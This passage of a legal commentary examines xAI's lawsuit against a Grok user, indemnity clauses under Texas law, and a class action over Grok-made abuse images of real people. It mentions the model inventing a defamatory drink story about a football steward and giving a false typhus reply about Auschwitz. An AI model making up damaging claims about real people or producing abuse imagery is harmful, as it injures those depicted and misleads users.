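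In the complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and says that Harwood "designed misleading prompts", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The Hamburg court, by contrast, had held that xAI adopted the bot's statements as its own.

The obvious criticism is that other people are suing xAI on the opposite theory. Lieff Cabraser's *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026) announces a suit for three people whose real photographs somebody had turned into abuse images with Grok. They allege that xAI knowingly designed and profited from a tool that could do this, and refused to take industry-standard precautions. Masnick generally thinks that users, not platforms, should answer for what users do, but he can't recall another platform suing a user for using its own tool. He also points out that Musk had publicly enjoyed and promoted the use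 of Grok to put people in bikinis.

The two theories can both apply to the same case, because a user can be guilty of making an illegal image while the company is at fault for making such images easy to produce. An indemnity also presupposes that the company may have to pay somebody, since otherwise the user would have little to reimburse.

It is harder to say whether xAI can make a user pay for the company's own mistakes. If Texas law applies, an indemnity covers a company's own negligence only if this is expressly stated in the contract and the clause is conspicuous. This may be why xAI describes the clause in its complaint as "clear and conspicuous". One man also probably could not pay for a class action. The lawsuit may be more useful to xAI as a warning to other users, and the complaint opens with a January 2026 post in which Musk threatened people who use Grok to make illegal content.

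### Who would pay for a racist reply

Masnick notes that xAI's argument also seems to cover lawful text, because it depends on users breaking the company's terms, not the law. xAI prohibits "harmful" and "abusive" activities as well as illegal ones, so a user who gets Grok to write a racist speech may be in breach even if the speech is lawful. The First Amendment restricts what the American government can punish, but it generally doesn't stop a company from enforcing its contract.

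The amount the user would owe depends on xAI's losses. If the speech insults an entire nationality, hardly anyone in the United States could sue xAI over it, so there would be little to reimburse. xAI would have to prove that this speech caused some other loss, such as an advertiser leaving.

A false statement about one person could cost the user far more. In the example of the football steward, the user asked only for something vicious, and the model made up the story about drink. If the steward sued xAI over such a story and won, xAI could still demand that the user reimburse it for the damages and lawyers' fees.

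The indemnity also covers users who did nothing wrong, because it applies to any loss related to a user's outputs, whatever the user asked for. If a student asks Grok an honest question about Auschwitz and gets the false reply about typhus, that reply counts as her output. If somebody sued xAI over it, the literal wording would make her pay, just as it would a neo-Nazi who had spent an hour coaxing out the same reply. A court would very probably refuse to enforce the clause against the student, but she might need a lawyer to contest it.
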